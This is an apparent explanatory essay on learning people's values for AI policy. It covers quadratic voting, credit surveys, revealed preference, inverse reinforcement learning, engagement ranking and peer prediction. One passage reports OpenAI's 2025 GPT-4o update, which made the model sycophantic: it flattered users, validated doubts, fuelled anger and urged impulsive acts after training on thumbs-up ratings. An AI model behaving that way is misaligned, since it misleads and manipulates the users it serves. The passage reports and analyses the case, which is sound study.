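The formula resembles the one for the user who paid r²/2 dollars for a probability r of getting a stricter chatbot. In both cases, people pay for a higher chance of getting what they want, and the price rises with the square of the amount they buy. But that user's payment affected only her own chatbot, while a vote affects everyone.

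If every vote had the same price, members would not buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake. On a small committee, each vote might raise the chance of passing by 10 percentage points, making a vote worth $4 to a member with $40 at stake and $2 to a member with $20 at stake. Under quadratic voting, the first member would buy two votes and the second would buy one. If votes cost $3 each, the first would keep buying until extra votes stopped making a difference, and the second would buy none.

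A steeper price has the opposite fault. If v votes cost v³ dollars, the member who cares twice as much buys only about 1.4 times as many votes. Only the quadratic price makes members buy votes in proportion to how much they care, because the cost of an additional vote then rises in proportion to the number already bought.

### When a minority should win

Suppose 100 residents vote on whether their town's public chatbot should start refusing questions about drug doses. The change is worth $100 to each of 20 residents, and each of the other 80 would pay $10 to avoid it. Supporters would gain $2,000 in total and opponents would lose $800, but an ordinary vote would reject the change by 80 to 20.

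Under quadratic voting, if everyone thinks a vote shifts the chance of passing by two percentage points, each supporter buys one vote for $1 and each opponent buys a tenth of a vote for one cent. The change passes by 20 votes to 8.

The outcome depends on the total amount each side would pay to get its way, so a minority whose members care more can still lose. If each opponent would pay $30 to avoid the change, their total loss from it would be $2,400. They would buy 0.3 votes each, and the change would fail by 24 votes to 20.

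### What happens when everyone thinks strategically

In these examples, everyone has the same p. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, work out what happens when each voter instead calculates the chance that her votes will matter, given how the others behave. They assume two options, that people can buy fractions of a vote, and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a voter. Each voter knows how much the result is worth to her, but not how much it is worth to anyone else. These values are drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows, with a highest and a lowest possible value.

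They prove that as the number of voters grows, the expected loss from choosing the wrong option shrinks to zero as a share of what is at stake. However, voters do not all have the same p. Everyone buys votes almost in proportion to how much they care when the average value is zero, but a few voters may behave very differently when the average favours one side.

Suppose a proposal's supporters value it more, in total, than its opponents value defeating it. If the supporters bought so many votes that the proposal was sure to pass, no single vote would matter and they would have no reason to buy any. If they bought very few, many opponents would each find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to defeat the proposal single-handedly. In equilibrium, the supporters buy just enough votes to deter all but the most extreme opponents from doing so.

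Someone with almost the strongest possible dislike of the proposal will buy enough votes to overturn the result. Lalley and Weyl call such people extremists. The chance that the electorate contains one is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. If there is one, the less valuable option usually wins, but that small risk also gives everyone else their reason to vote.

This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, because the best number of votes to buy depends on what other people do. Someone who expects a close result should buy more votes than someone who cares just as much but expects a landslide. The number of votes a person buys therefore depends partly on their beliefs about the election and about the proposal, just as Dana's utility for a style of assistant could depend on her beliefs about that style.

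The incentive is also tiny in a large electorate. When the average value favours one side, the number of votes a typical voter buys shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters, and her payment shrinks in proportion to 1/N². With a million voters and stakes of a few hundred dollars each, most people would spend far less than a cent, and buying ten times too many votes would cost them almost nothing.

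Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, doubt that real voters would behave as the theory predicts. Lalley and Weyl assume that everyone votes, but people choose whether to vote, and their reasons for voting may also affect how many votes they buy. Kaplow and Kominers think social and psychological forces would mostly determine the result. For example, a voter might buy five votes because it feels good to support a cause, regardless of how likely those votes are to affect the result.

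### Credits instead of money

Buying votes with money favours the rich. If two residents care equally about an issue but a dollar matters a tenth as much to one of them, she will buy ten times as many votes. Defenders of quadratic voting reply that the price limits this advantage, since ten times as many votes cost a hundred times as much. But the richer resident may still be willing to pay, because she has more money to spare.

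Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos suggested giving everyone the same number of credits to divide among several yes/no issues. Casting v votes on an issue uses v² credits. This removes the influence of wealth but changes what the votes measure.

Casella and Sanchez (2017) derive the best way to spend the credits in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*. If a voter thinks a vote is equally likely to matter on every issue, she should use her whole budget and cast votes in proportion to what each issue is worth to her. With 100 credits and two issues worth 3 and 4 to her, she casts 6 and 8 votes, which use 36 and 64 credits. The table shows how her ballot would change in other cases.

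| Voter's situation | Worth of issues A and B | Votes on A | Votes on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares a little about both | 3 and 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Cares ten times as much about both | 30 and 40 | 6 | 8 |
| Thinks votes on A are twice as likely to matter | 30 and 40 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Has a third issue on the ballot, worth 120 | 30 and 40 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

A voter who cares ten times as much as another about both issues casts the same ballot, so credits don't show who cares more. Credits have no use outside the vote, so even someone who hardly cares about any of the issues will spend them all, whereas she could keep money for something else.

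A ballot also doesn't reliably show what one person cares about most. A voter who cares more about issue B may still cast more votes on issue A if she thinks her votes there are more likely to change the outcome. Someone who read her ballot without knowing this would wrongly conclude that she cares more about A.

Casella and Sanchez give two conditions under which adding up the votes still finds the most valuable option on each issue. One is that everyone cares about the whole list of issues to a similar degree, which may be roughly true if the list is very long. The other is that we choose to measure welfare as if everyone did. This may be fair, but it is a moral choice, and we can't learn from the ballots whether it matches how much people care.

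A company could give users credits to vote on ten chatbot policies. If users ignored their chances of influencing each policy, the company could learn that one user cares more about medical caution than about politeness. It still wouldn't know whether she cares more about medical caution than another user does.

Both versions have a further problem when a single vote has more than two options. Georgescu and colleagues show that a voter may do better by giving more votes to another option than to her favourite, as she might in an ordinary vote among three chatbot policies.

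### Deals, fake accounts and the choice of questions

The quadratic price makes it cheaper for several people to split a purchase of votes than for one person to buy them all. Someone who buys six votes alone pays $36. If a friend who doesn't care about the issue buys three of them, the two people pay $9 each, or $18 in total.

Georgescu and colleagues point out that the friend loses $9, and argue that people would join such a scheme only if they lost nothing by it. But the person who wants the votes could pay the friend $10. She would then spend $19 instead of $36, and the friend would gain $1.

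Credits allow similar deals without payment. Suppose two people have 100 credits each, and each cares about only one issue, but not the same one. Alone, each can cast 10 votes on her own issue. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two issues, each issue gets about 14 votes.

Fake accounts have the same effect as friends. In the money version, a person with ten accounts can cast ten votes for $10 instead of $100. In the credit version, each extra account brings a new budget, so a second account doubles her votes, just as it would in an ordinary election. Organisers therefore must check identities in either version, but failing to do so does more harm when they sell votes for money.

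Defenders of quadratic voting cite an analysis by Weyl. Georgescu and colleagues summarise it as showing that the method is somewhat robust to certain kinds of collusion and fraud, but they still consider collusion its most worrying weakness. A secret ballot makes deals harder to enforce, because neither partner can check that the other voted as agreed.

But secret ballots aren't always allowed. Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting, with equal credits and an anonymous digital ballot, to decide which spending bills to prioritise. According to Gitcoin's *Quadratic voting*, a web page that promotes the method, a court ruled in January 2024 that the anonymous voting conflicted with the state's open meetings law. Publishing the ballots would satisfy such a law, but it would let legislators check whether their partners had kept a deal.

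Whoever writes the list of issues also has power over the result. In the last row of the table, adding a third issue cuts the voter's support for the other two by more than 60%. An organiser could weaken support for medical caution by adding a question that its supporters care about intensely, which would leave them fewer credits to spend on caution.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change which option wins, provided people don't change their votes on the original options. But a voter who has spent her whole budget can support the copy only by taking credits away from something else. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an organiser changing the winner by adding copies.

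### What surveys with credits have found

Credits may still improve a survey that decides nothing. *Quadratic Voting*, by the campaign group RadicalxChange, argues that respondents in ordinary polls compete for attention and so have an incentive to "shout". A respondent can choose the strongest answer to every question on a Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but with credits, a stronger answer to one question leaves fewer credits for the others.

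*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) compared quadratic voting with a Likert scale in a survey of American voters on ten policies, including abortion, the minimum wage and gun background checks. The survey randomly assigned people to rate the policies on a seven-point Likert scale, to vote on them using 100 credits, or to do the first and then the second. Just over 1,000 people completed each version.

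People using credits seemed to take more care. They spent 132 seconds on the questions and revised 35% of their answers, compared with 102 seconds and 8% for the Likert group. But some of this extra work came from fitting the votes into the budget, and people may have revised an answer because they ran out of credits rather than because they had reconsidered the policy.

Answers were also less extreme and usually closer to a bell curve. Quarfoot and colleagues count this in favour of credits, but a budget would have this effect whatever people thought, because extreme answers use up more credits.

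Better evidence comes from a later question, which asked people what issues they would like more information about so that they could take action. Among people who gave a policy the strongest support on the Likert scale, 42% wanted more information about it. Among those who cast at least three votes for a policy, 43% did, and those who cast more than three were more likely to want information than those who cast exactly three. Credits therefore separated degrees of interest that the Likert scale had recorded as the same, although ticking a box for information is a weak sign that someone will act.

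Quarfoot and colleagues suggest that quadratic voting should give respondents strong incentives to be truthful. That doesn't apply to their survey, because the votes decided nothing, so p was zero. Any improvement must have come from making people compare the issues.

The budget may also have led some respondents to vote on policies they had no view about, just to use up spare credits. Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on an issue. Respondents also liked the experience slightly less than the Likert survey, rating it 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5, and some complained that the budget stopped them from saying how they felt.

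According to a summary by the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), a research group at the University of Illinois, Cheng and colleagues compared survey answers with how much participants said they would donate to each of several causes if they won $35. Answers given with credits matched these amounts better than Likert answers did, and medium and large credit budgets worked better than small ones.

Donations cost the giver money, so they are better evidence than survey answers. But dividing $35 among causes is much more like dividing credits than like filling in a Likert scale, which may explain part of the match. The lab itself asks whether the quadratic price matters or whether any limited budget would work as well.

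A pilot in Brisbane tested whether credits make surveys more useful to politicians. City councillors received summaries of residents' views from either a Likert survey or one with credits (Bassetti, Chen and Dias, *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*). Councillors' votes followed residents' views about equally closely in both groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, a one-point increase in public support went with a 0.74-point increase in support among councillors who saw the credit results and a 0.71-point increase among those who saw the Likert results. With about 25 councillors, the pilot could have detected only a large difference.

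Bassetti and colleagues also cite earlier research, co-authored by Chen, in which credits were better than Likert scales at showing which issues people cared about most. In one of those experiments, adding a question about each issue's personal importance also helped identify people who would act on their opinions, though credits did so more consistently. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by adding this question, which is easier to answer.

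### Four propositions in California

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez tested a simplified form of quadratic voting with real money at stake. They recruited 647 Californians online and asked them to vote on four proposals prepared for that year's state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Participants also divided 100 points among the proposals to show how important each was to them.

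About half the participants then used quadratic voting. They could cast one ordinary vote on each proposal, or fewer but heavier votes: three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2. These weights are close to what four credits would give. For each proposal that passed, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working in its favour. The other half received one bonus vote to add to a proposal of their choice.

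Neither method changed the result on any proposal. To see what might happen in other electorates, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from the participants and reran the votes. They scored the results by the points people had assigned, with 0% for choosing at random and 100% for always choosing the side with more points. On average, quadratic voting scored 98% and majority voting 94%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

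A minority won at least one proposal in about 30% of the simulated elections with quadratic voting. When the simulations used the votes people actually cast, 36% of the elections with a minority win had a worse overall result than majority voting would have given. According to the theory, 24% of participants should have chosen the single heavy vote, given their points, but 40% did.

The scores also depend on people assigning their points honestly, which Casella and Sanchez did not reward. They considered paying people a bonus in proportion to the points they had put on proposals where their side won, but this would have encouraged people to put points where they expected an easy win. They decided that a sound reward would be too cumbersome for an online survey. The experiment can therefore show that quadratic voting roughly follows what people say about their priorities, but not that it makes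 them more honest.

### Quadratic voting on how AI should behave

Sharma, Kwon and colleagues used quadratic voting in *Inclusive.AI* to ask people how an image generator should handle stereotypes. The 183 participants included people with visual impairments and people from Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. They looked at a DALL·E picture of a nurse helping a CEO, discussed it with a chatbot and with one another, then voted on what the developer should do. The options were to keep the current model, use more information about the user, track users' preferences, or let users add tags to their requests.

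The experiment had four groups, two using quadratic voting and two using a weighted ranking. In one group of each pair, everyone had the same number of voting tokens, while in the other, a fifth of the people held 80% of the tokens.

According to the paper's abstract, these arrangements led to different winners. But in its detailed results for 102 of the participants, tracking users' preferences received the largest average share of people's tokens in all four groups, between 30% and 34%. The runner-up was tags in both quadratic groups and using more information about the user in both ranking groups.

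These shares don't show which option won, because under quadratic voting the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens, and some people had far more tokens than others. Even if the winner was different, the voting method might not be the cause. Each group had different people, and these four had only 24 to 27 members each, so their views may have differed from the start.

In a second experiment, reported in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues asked 114 Americans how a language model should describe a video of a presidential debate. They compared quadratic voting with a method in which people divided their voting power among the options, again with equal or unequal tokens. The option to provide more specific facts had the largest average share in all four groups, from 33% to 43%.

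In the image experiment, participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic arrangement overall. On specific measures, people in the quadratic groups rated their voting method about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale, but gave the process slightly lower marks for participation and civil liberties. In the debate experiment, quadratic voting with equal tokens had the lowest average rating of the four arrangements, at 3.89, and quadratic voting with unequal tokens had the highest, at 4.17.

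Perceived fairness matters to a developer that wants the public to accept its decisions, but it doesn't show whether people voted honestly. A participant in the image experiment who most wanted tags could have put all her tokens on tracking preferences to keep the current model from winning, and still have rated the vote perfectly fair.

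## What can be learned about values from choices people already make?

Quadratic voting and the lotteries described earlier require people to fill in a ballot or name a price. A company could instead look at what people already buy, watch and click on. A user who pays $12 for a stricter chatbot could have spent the $12 on something else, so she has little reason to buy it unless she wants it. Nobody needs to reward her for choosing honestly, because choosing dishonestly would leave her with the wrong product.

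### Revealed preference

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer demand on the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. If someone buys one set of goods when she could have afforded another, economists using the theory infer that she prefers the first. They call this revealed preference.

Suppose a service sells both instant medical answers from a chatbot and answers that a pharmacist has checked. One user spends $10 a week on them.

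| Week | Price of an instant answer | Price of a checked answer | What she buys | What the other week's purchase would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 instant, 4 checked | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 instant, 2 checked | $8 |

In week 1 she could have made the week 2 purchase and had $2 left over, so she seems to prefer the week 1 purchase. But in week 2 she could have made the week 1 purchase and had $2 left over. If she always prefers more answers to fewer, no fixed ranking can explain both choices. Her wants may have changed, perhaps because her child was ill in week 1, or she may have constructed a new preference each week.

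In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that any finite list of a shopper's purchases is consistent exactly when some utility function, rising with the amount of each good, makes every purchase the best she could afford. One purchase beats another if she could have afforded the other when she bought the first. Her purchases are consistent if, whenever a chain of such comparisons leads from purchase A to purchase B, A was not cheaper than B when she bought B.

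Suppose she had instead bought 6 instant and 2 checked answers in week 1, and 2 instant and 6 checked in week 2. Each purchase would have cost $14 in the other week, which is over her $10 budget, so the two choices don't conflict. If a is the number of instant answers and b the number of checked ones, one utility function that fits is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. At week 1 prices, $10 buys at most a + 2b = 10, which her purchase reaches. The same is true of 2a + b in week 2.

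Under this function, she is indifferent between the two purchases. But the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b + 2 also fits her choices, and it gives the week 2 purchase a value of 12 and the week 1 purchase a value of 10. Adding the 2 to a + 2b instead reverses the ranking. She couldn't have afforded either purchase in the week she bought the other, so her choices don't show which she prefers.

### Different reasons for the same choice

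Most choices also depend on beliefs, so Ana and Ben could both prefer refusal before the trial for different reasons. If w is the utility someone gives a refusal and h is the share of answers they expect to be harmful, answering is worth 1 − h to them. Choosing refusal therefore shows only that w + h is greater than 1.

Watching many such choices may not help much. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) examines a statistical model of how people choose between uncertain options. At realistic sample sizes, one can estimate from the choices how good each option seems to a person overall, but can barely separate her beliefs from her utilities, because a change in one can offset a change in the other.

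The company could do better by offering versions with known error rates. Ana, who values a refusal at 0.75, would switch to a version that answers once its rate of harmful answers fell below 25%. Ben, who values a refusal at 0.96, would switch only once it fell below 4%. Those switch points reveal their values if they both believe the advertised rates.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in 1977. People sometimes do what they think is right even though another option would leave them better off, which he called commitment. A nurse who would find the answers useful might still choose the version that refuses, because she thinks hospital staff ought to look doses up. Her choice reflects her values, but a company that assumed she was choosing what suited her would wrongly conclude that she had little use for the answers.

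Commitments can also make sensible choices look inconsistent. In another of Sen's examples, a polite dinner guest takes an apple if there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one for somebody else. An observer who recorded only whether she took an apple would think her preference between an apple and nothing had reversed.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Computer scientists face similar problems when they want a machine to work out what a person is trying to achieve. In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead observes behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

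Inferring values from choices can work well in narrow settings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

Ng and Russell noticed that a reward of zero everywhere fits anything a person does, because all behaviour is then equally rewarded and therefore optimal. Early methods dealt with this by choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Later methods usually assume that people make mistakes, but that they make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than ones that lose little. The accuracy of the inferred reward then depends on whether this assumption is correct.

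### Why simplicity does not help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a machine could learn about a person's values from her behaviour without assuming any particular account of how those values produce it. They describe the person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner represents all her reasoning and biases, and it turns the reward into behaviour π. The machine observes π and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

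Every possible reward belongs to some such pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π anyway. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all. An obvious reply is that the machine should choose the simplest pair, as scientists prefer simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be:

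| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the least immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly irrational and dislikes everything she does |

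A program for any of these needs little more than a description of π. A sensible account of a person would have to be longer, because it must specify her biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and the account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Even if the machine somehow excluded the absurd pairs, it would face another problem. Take any sensible pair (p, R) and define an opposite planner by

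(−p)(R) = p(−R).

If we give this opposite planner the opposite reward, the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Suppose a mother checks the dose before she gives her child medicine. One explanation is that she wants the child to get well and plans sensibly to achieve this. Another is that she wants the child to suffer but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. The second explanation is absurd, but a program that encodes it is only slightly longer than one that encodes the first. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer would not show which is right.

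Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account must be more complex than the absurd ones, and they cite the variety of human biases as support. Their results also depend on the programming language, since a language could be designed in which the sensible account is a single character. But in any ordinary language the opposite pair is about as simple as the sensible one, which is enough to show that simplicity can't identify what a person wants.

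Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't derive these from observation. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A developer could also ask users which of their choices they regret, but would then be relying on users' answers again, with nothing to reward honesty.

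### Which ambiguities matter

Ambiguity is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same behaviour, because a machine can then use any of them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out when this happens, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose.

One harmless change is to pay a machine a bonus for reaching a state and take the bonus back when it leaves. Formally, Φ(s) is the bonus for state s, and the reward for moving from s to s′ rises by

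γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the rate at which the machine discounts future rewards. The bonuses cancel along any route, so the best route stays the same. Skalse and colleagues show that for most kinds of data, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the machine will act in the same environment in which it observed people.

The ambiguity can matter a lot if the environment changes. Suppose a company has learned that Ben gives a refusal a utility of 0.96 and an answer an average utility of 0.95 when 5% of answers are harmful. It doesn't know the separate utilities he gives to correct and harmful answers. The table shows two of the many possibilities.

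| Utility of a correct answer | Utility of a harmful answer | Average if 5% are harmful | Average if 30% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.20 |

With the current chatbot, refusing is the better choice under both rows. If a new model gives harmful answers 30% of the time, refusing is still better under the first row, but answering is better under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that if an action's chances of leading to each result differ between the two environments, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any value in the new one. This result applies when people care about what happens as well as what they do, as anyone who worries about harm does.

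Observing people in several environments can help. If the company also learned that answering is worth 0.70 to Ben when 30% of answers are harmful, only the first row would fit. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the company would still need a model of how Ben's wants lead to his choices. Most models assume, for example, that people are neutral about risk, but people often aren't. Skalse and Abate think researchers will never fully remove such errors or the remaining ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

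Choices between two options show how this can go wrong. Under the model that Skalse and colleagues analyse, people choose the better option more reliably when it is much better, so the frequency of each choice shows the size of the difference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds two other influences, how much attention people pay and which option they choose by default:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

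If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the log-odds of choosing A are about 1. Perhaps they pay full attention (a weight of 1) and A is better by 1 unit, or they pay half attention (0.5) and A is better by 2. Or A may be worse by 1 unit but longer, and a habit of choosing longer responses adds 2 in its favour. More data of the same kind would estimate the 73% more precisely without showing which explanation is right.

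### Attempts to narrow the possibilities

Researchers have recently tried to reduce the ambiguity by adding information that ordinary behaviour lacks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes recording people's behaviour on tasks where the researchers already know the reward, so that a machine can learn how behaviour relates to what people are trying to achieve. This seems promising for tasks such as moving objects around a room. Applying it to values would require assuming that people pursue their own ends the same way they pursue a goal an experimenter gives them.

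Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards from the behaviour of several imperfect people. They set a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of optimal, then keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Adding people can only narrow this set, and with enough varied people the method can recover the right set of rewards even if nobody acts optimally.

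Someone has to decide how irrational each person might be, so the limits are normative assumptions expressed as numbers. A reward that is the same everywhere still satisfies the limits, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to exclude it. The method also assumes that everyone is pursuing the same reward. This may be reasonable for people demonstrating how to drive, but Ana and Ben have different values, and treating that difference as error would defeat the purpose of learning what each of them values.

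*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an AI system can tell a biased user from an unbiased one. Suppose a source of advice is right 60% of the time, and a user mistakes a quarter of its failures for successes. She will think it is right 70% of the time, and will choose it exactly as often as an unbiased user would choose a source that really was right 70% of the time. The paper proves that someone who sees only her choices can never tell the two cases apart.

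They then let the system make the user's chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user learns from the failures and switches. A user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts bad results from an option she already trusts, stays with it. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on what the user already believes. For instance, someone who overlooks some successes but notices every failure will react to the failures as an unbiased user does. A medical chatbot also couldn't use this test, because it would have to give people bad answers on purpose.

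### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies infer what users want from their behaviour on a large scale. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

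In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown first and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The table compares the engagement ranking with the latest tweets in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the answers typically vary.

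| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Their behaviour alone suggests that they preferred it, but their answers support this only very weakly for tweets in general and contradict it for political tweets.

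The answers are also an imperfect standard, because nothing rewarded honesty and some people may not have wanted to admit that they enjoy angry tweets. Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking based on the answers. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement ranking, but partisanship fell mainly because people saw fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The stated preferences may therefore include a real wish to avoid opponents, which is different from a wish for calmer debate.

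AI developers also learn from users' reactions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

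Before releasing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. Within days the company decided that this had been "the wrong call" and restored the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

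This case is weaker evidence of a gap between behaviour and endorsement than the Twitter study, because OpenAI did not report asking the same users what they thought of the flattery on reflection. OpenAI also says it can't blame the buttons alone. But the case shows how a developer can misread a thumbs-up. A user who presses the button after a flattering reply may be truthfully reporting that she enjoyed it, without wanting a chatbot that always agrees with her.

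### Users who know that someone is watching

The choices discussed so far are hard to interpret even though people had no reason to mislead anyone. People can have such a reason when they know that a company is learning from what they do. A listener may enjoy a song but skip it because she fears that the app will play ten more like it. Suppose hearing the song is worth 1 to her, and each of the ten extra songs would be worth 0.2 less than what she would otherwise hear. By skipping the song, she loses 1 but avoids a loss of 2.

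Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, looked for this kind of behaviour with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the results of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half the participants that the player would use their behaviour to recommend music to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general population's music tastes.

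Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the player would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They told the rest nothing new. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, so differences between the groups could not come from the music.

Participants who thought the player was tracking their likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as those who thought it was tracking their listening time. People who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure from those who did not. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but Cen and colleagues argue that this can't account for most of the effect.

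In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adjusted their behaviour on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too much of them later. Others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods.

Much of this behavior is honest. Someone who presses "like" more often because she thinks the music player records it may be trying to show the company what she enjoys. They both want her to get good recommendations, so she has reason to help. But the company can misunderstand her if it doesn't know how she thinks the player works. She might skip a song because she dislikes it, or because she likes it but doesn't want many more like it.

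The two sides' interests can diverge further if the company uses everyone's behaviour to set one policy for all. A user who wants chatbots to be more cautious could press thumbs-down on every answer about drug doses, including the ones she found useful. Pressing the button takes almost no effort, so even a tiny chance of changing the policy could make it worthwhile.

Purchases are harder to use in this way. Suppose the company decided how strict its free chatbot should be by counting subscriptions to the stricter version. A nurse who wanted answers for herself but refusals for everyone else could subscribe just to raise the count. But she would have to pay for a version she didn't want to use, and with a million customers her subscription would hardly affect the count.

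## Can other people's answers, or one's own later judgement, stand in for the missing outcome?

No public event can check a report of values, so some researchers have proposed using other people's answers. Another option could be to use what people conclude after more time to think. The earlier proof assumes that payments depend only on a report and public events, and that people with the same beliefs can have different values. Schemes based on other people's answers drop both assumptions.

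### Peer prediction

The simplest form of peer prediction pays two people if they give the same answer. In 2004 von Ahn and Dabbish built a game on this principle, in which two strangers see the same picture and earn points for describing it in the same words. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does best to type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. The game rewards her for giving the answer she expects from her partner, even when she knows a better one.

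Suppose half of all products are good, and that a good product pleases 85% of its buyers and a bad one 45%. A buyer who disliked a product will think it is probably bad, but she will put the chance that the next buyer will like it at 54%. If the website pays her for agreeing with the next buyer, she will say she liked it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a scheme that avoids this problem.

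Under peer prediction, the website turns a buyer's report into a forecast of the next buyer's report. "Disliked" becomes a 54% chance that the next buyer will like the product, and "liked" becomes a 71% chance. The website then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, using the next buyer's report as the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, a buyer who disliked the product expects to lose 0.69 if she says so and 0.75 if she lies. She doesn't have to do any calculations, as long as she trusts the website to do them correctly.

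Her incentive to be honest depends on the next buyer being honest, so the mechanism has a truthful equilibrium but is not strategyproof. The website must also know how buyers' experiences are related. It can estimate this from past ratings, and Miller and colleagues suggest separate estimates for people with different tastes, such as fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies.

A rater who knows something else about her peers can still have a reason to lie. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the organisers ask only for her own opinion, she may misstate it so that the forecast based on it is closer to what she expects them to say.

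Jurca and Faltings (2011) prove in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* that the organiser needs to know something about people's background beliefs. Suppose one user expects refusal to be slightly unpopular, as if she had already met two people who favour it and three who don't. She favours it herself, which makes three of each. Another user starts with the opposite expectation and opposes refusal, so his count is also three of each. Both now think the next person is equally likely to say yes or no. Any payment based on the next person's answer that makes "yes" strictly better for her also makes it strictly better for him, even though his honest answer is "no".

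Jurca and Faltings therefore settle for a weaker aim. The organiser publishes a running tally, and people give answers that move it towards what they think is the true spread of opinion. If the tally starts with three options tied, someone who thinks the third has only 20% support will choose one of the others, even if she favours the third herself. As people learn from the tally, it approaches the true spread. A company could use such a tally to learn how common each view is, but it couldn't assume that each person's answer was her own view.

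### The Bayesian truth serum

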